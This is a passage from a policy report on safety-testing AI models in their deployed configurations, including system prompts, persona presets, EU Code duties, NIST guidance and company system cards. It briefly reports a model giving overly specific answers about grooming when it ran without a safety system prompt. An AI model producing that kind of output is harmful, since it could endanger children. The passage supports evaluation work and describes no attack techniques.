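These duties come close to requiring tests of deployed configurations, but only for large-scale risks. Every signatory must assess the risks from weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider other possible systemic risks, including discrimination and hateful content. A sarcastic preset that gives poor medical advice would probably fall outside the Code unless the harm was very widespread.

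The Code refers to "the system prompt", although a model may have many. In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, Chan (2026) argues that signatories must supply the prompts for all their own products that use the model. Chan's example is Grok 4, whose chat prompt told the model to take a non-partisan view of certain political questions, while its API prompt did not. If Chan is right, the report should also include persona presets, since they are part of the system prompt. But a company could report a preset's text without testing how the model behaves with it.

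Signing the Code is optional, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with EU law. The Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Guidance in the United States is voluntary. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from NIST, the national standards institute, proposes practices for testing language models and was open for comment until 31 March 2026. NIST's ARIA programme extends testing from the model to "the combined system of models and people". This could reveal harm that depends on how users react to a persona, which tests of single answers would miss.

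A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover adversarial testing. It refers readers to other guidance, including NIST's draft, on designing scaffolding around AI agents.

### What the companies report

In its system cards, Anthropic clearly states which prompt it used. It made the same comparison for Claude Opus 5 and again found that the claude.ai prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. But its claude.ai tests left out production safeguards such as real-time monitoring, so they did not cover the whole deployed configuration.

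OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use. Its system card for Astra also covers browsing and workplace settings. Real requests make a test more realistic, but a model may answer the same request differently under another personality. Such results are therefore most useful when the developer also names the prompt and personality used.

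The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies, including Google and xAI, with the EU Code's rules on drawing out a model's full abilities. Those rules are about finding the worst a model can do, so meeting them would not show how a consumer preset changes ordinary answers. xAI has described testing new models with the prompt and tools of its X bot but has published few details.

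Outside testers may find it hard to reproduce a deployed configuration. *Configuration, Not Conscience* found that in five matched Anthropic releases, leaked prompts were five to eight times as long as the published versions. Filters add to the difficulty. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's own apps passed flagged requests from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, while the same requests sent through the API produced a refusal. Evaluators had to decide whether to count Opus 4.8's answers, so their scores described different configurations of Fable 5.

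### Dividing the work between companies

Often one company trains the model and another writes the instructions. The model provider knows the training data and can change the weights, but it cannot foresee every customer's prompt. The customer knows its own prompt and users but usually cannot see the training data. For a similar reason, Chan concludes that the EU Code probably does not require providers to report their customers' prompts.

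The company that writes the instructions should be responsible for testing the finished product, because it chose to add the style and only it can run the exact prompt before release. More companies may be involved than the developer realises. When a developer used DALL-E 3 through Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI had trained the model, Microsoft's service rewrote the request, and the developer supplied the style. Testing the finished pictures would have covered all three contributions, even if the developer could not inspect the first two.

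The company that trained the model shares this responsibility. Anthropic advises developers using its API to add safeguards to their own system prompts, because without the claude.ai prompt the model more often gave overly specific answers about subjects such as grooming. That advice is much more useful when the test results come with it. Model providers could also test a range of typical personas and formats, publish the cues known to cause problems, and notify customers before replacing a model.

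A small company may lack the staff to design a good contrast test, even if it can afford the $240 version. Model providers could supply ready-made requests and scoring tools that customers run with their own prompts. The European Commission's Code already lists tools for other companies among its examples of safety measures. Signatories must also make it easier for customers to report serious incidents, and must tell customers about any direct reporting channel. A provider with reports from many customers could recognise that the same style was causing problems in several products and look for the cause in its training data.
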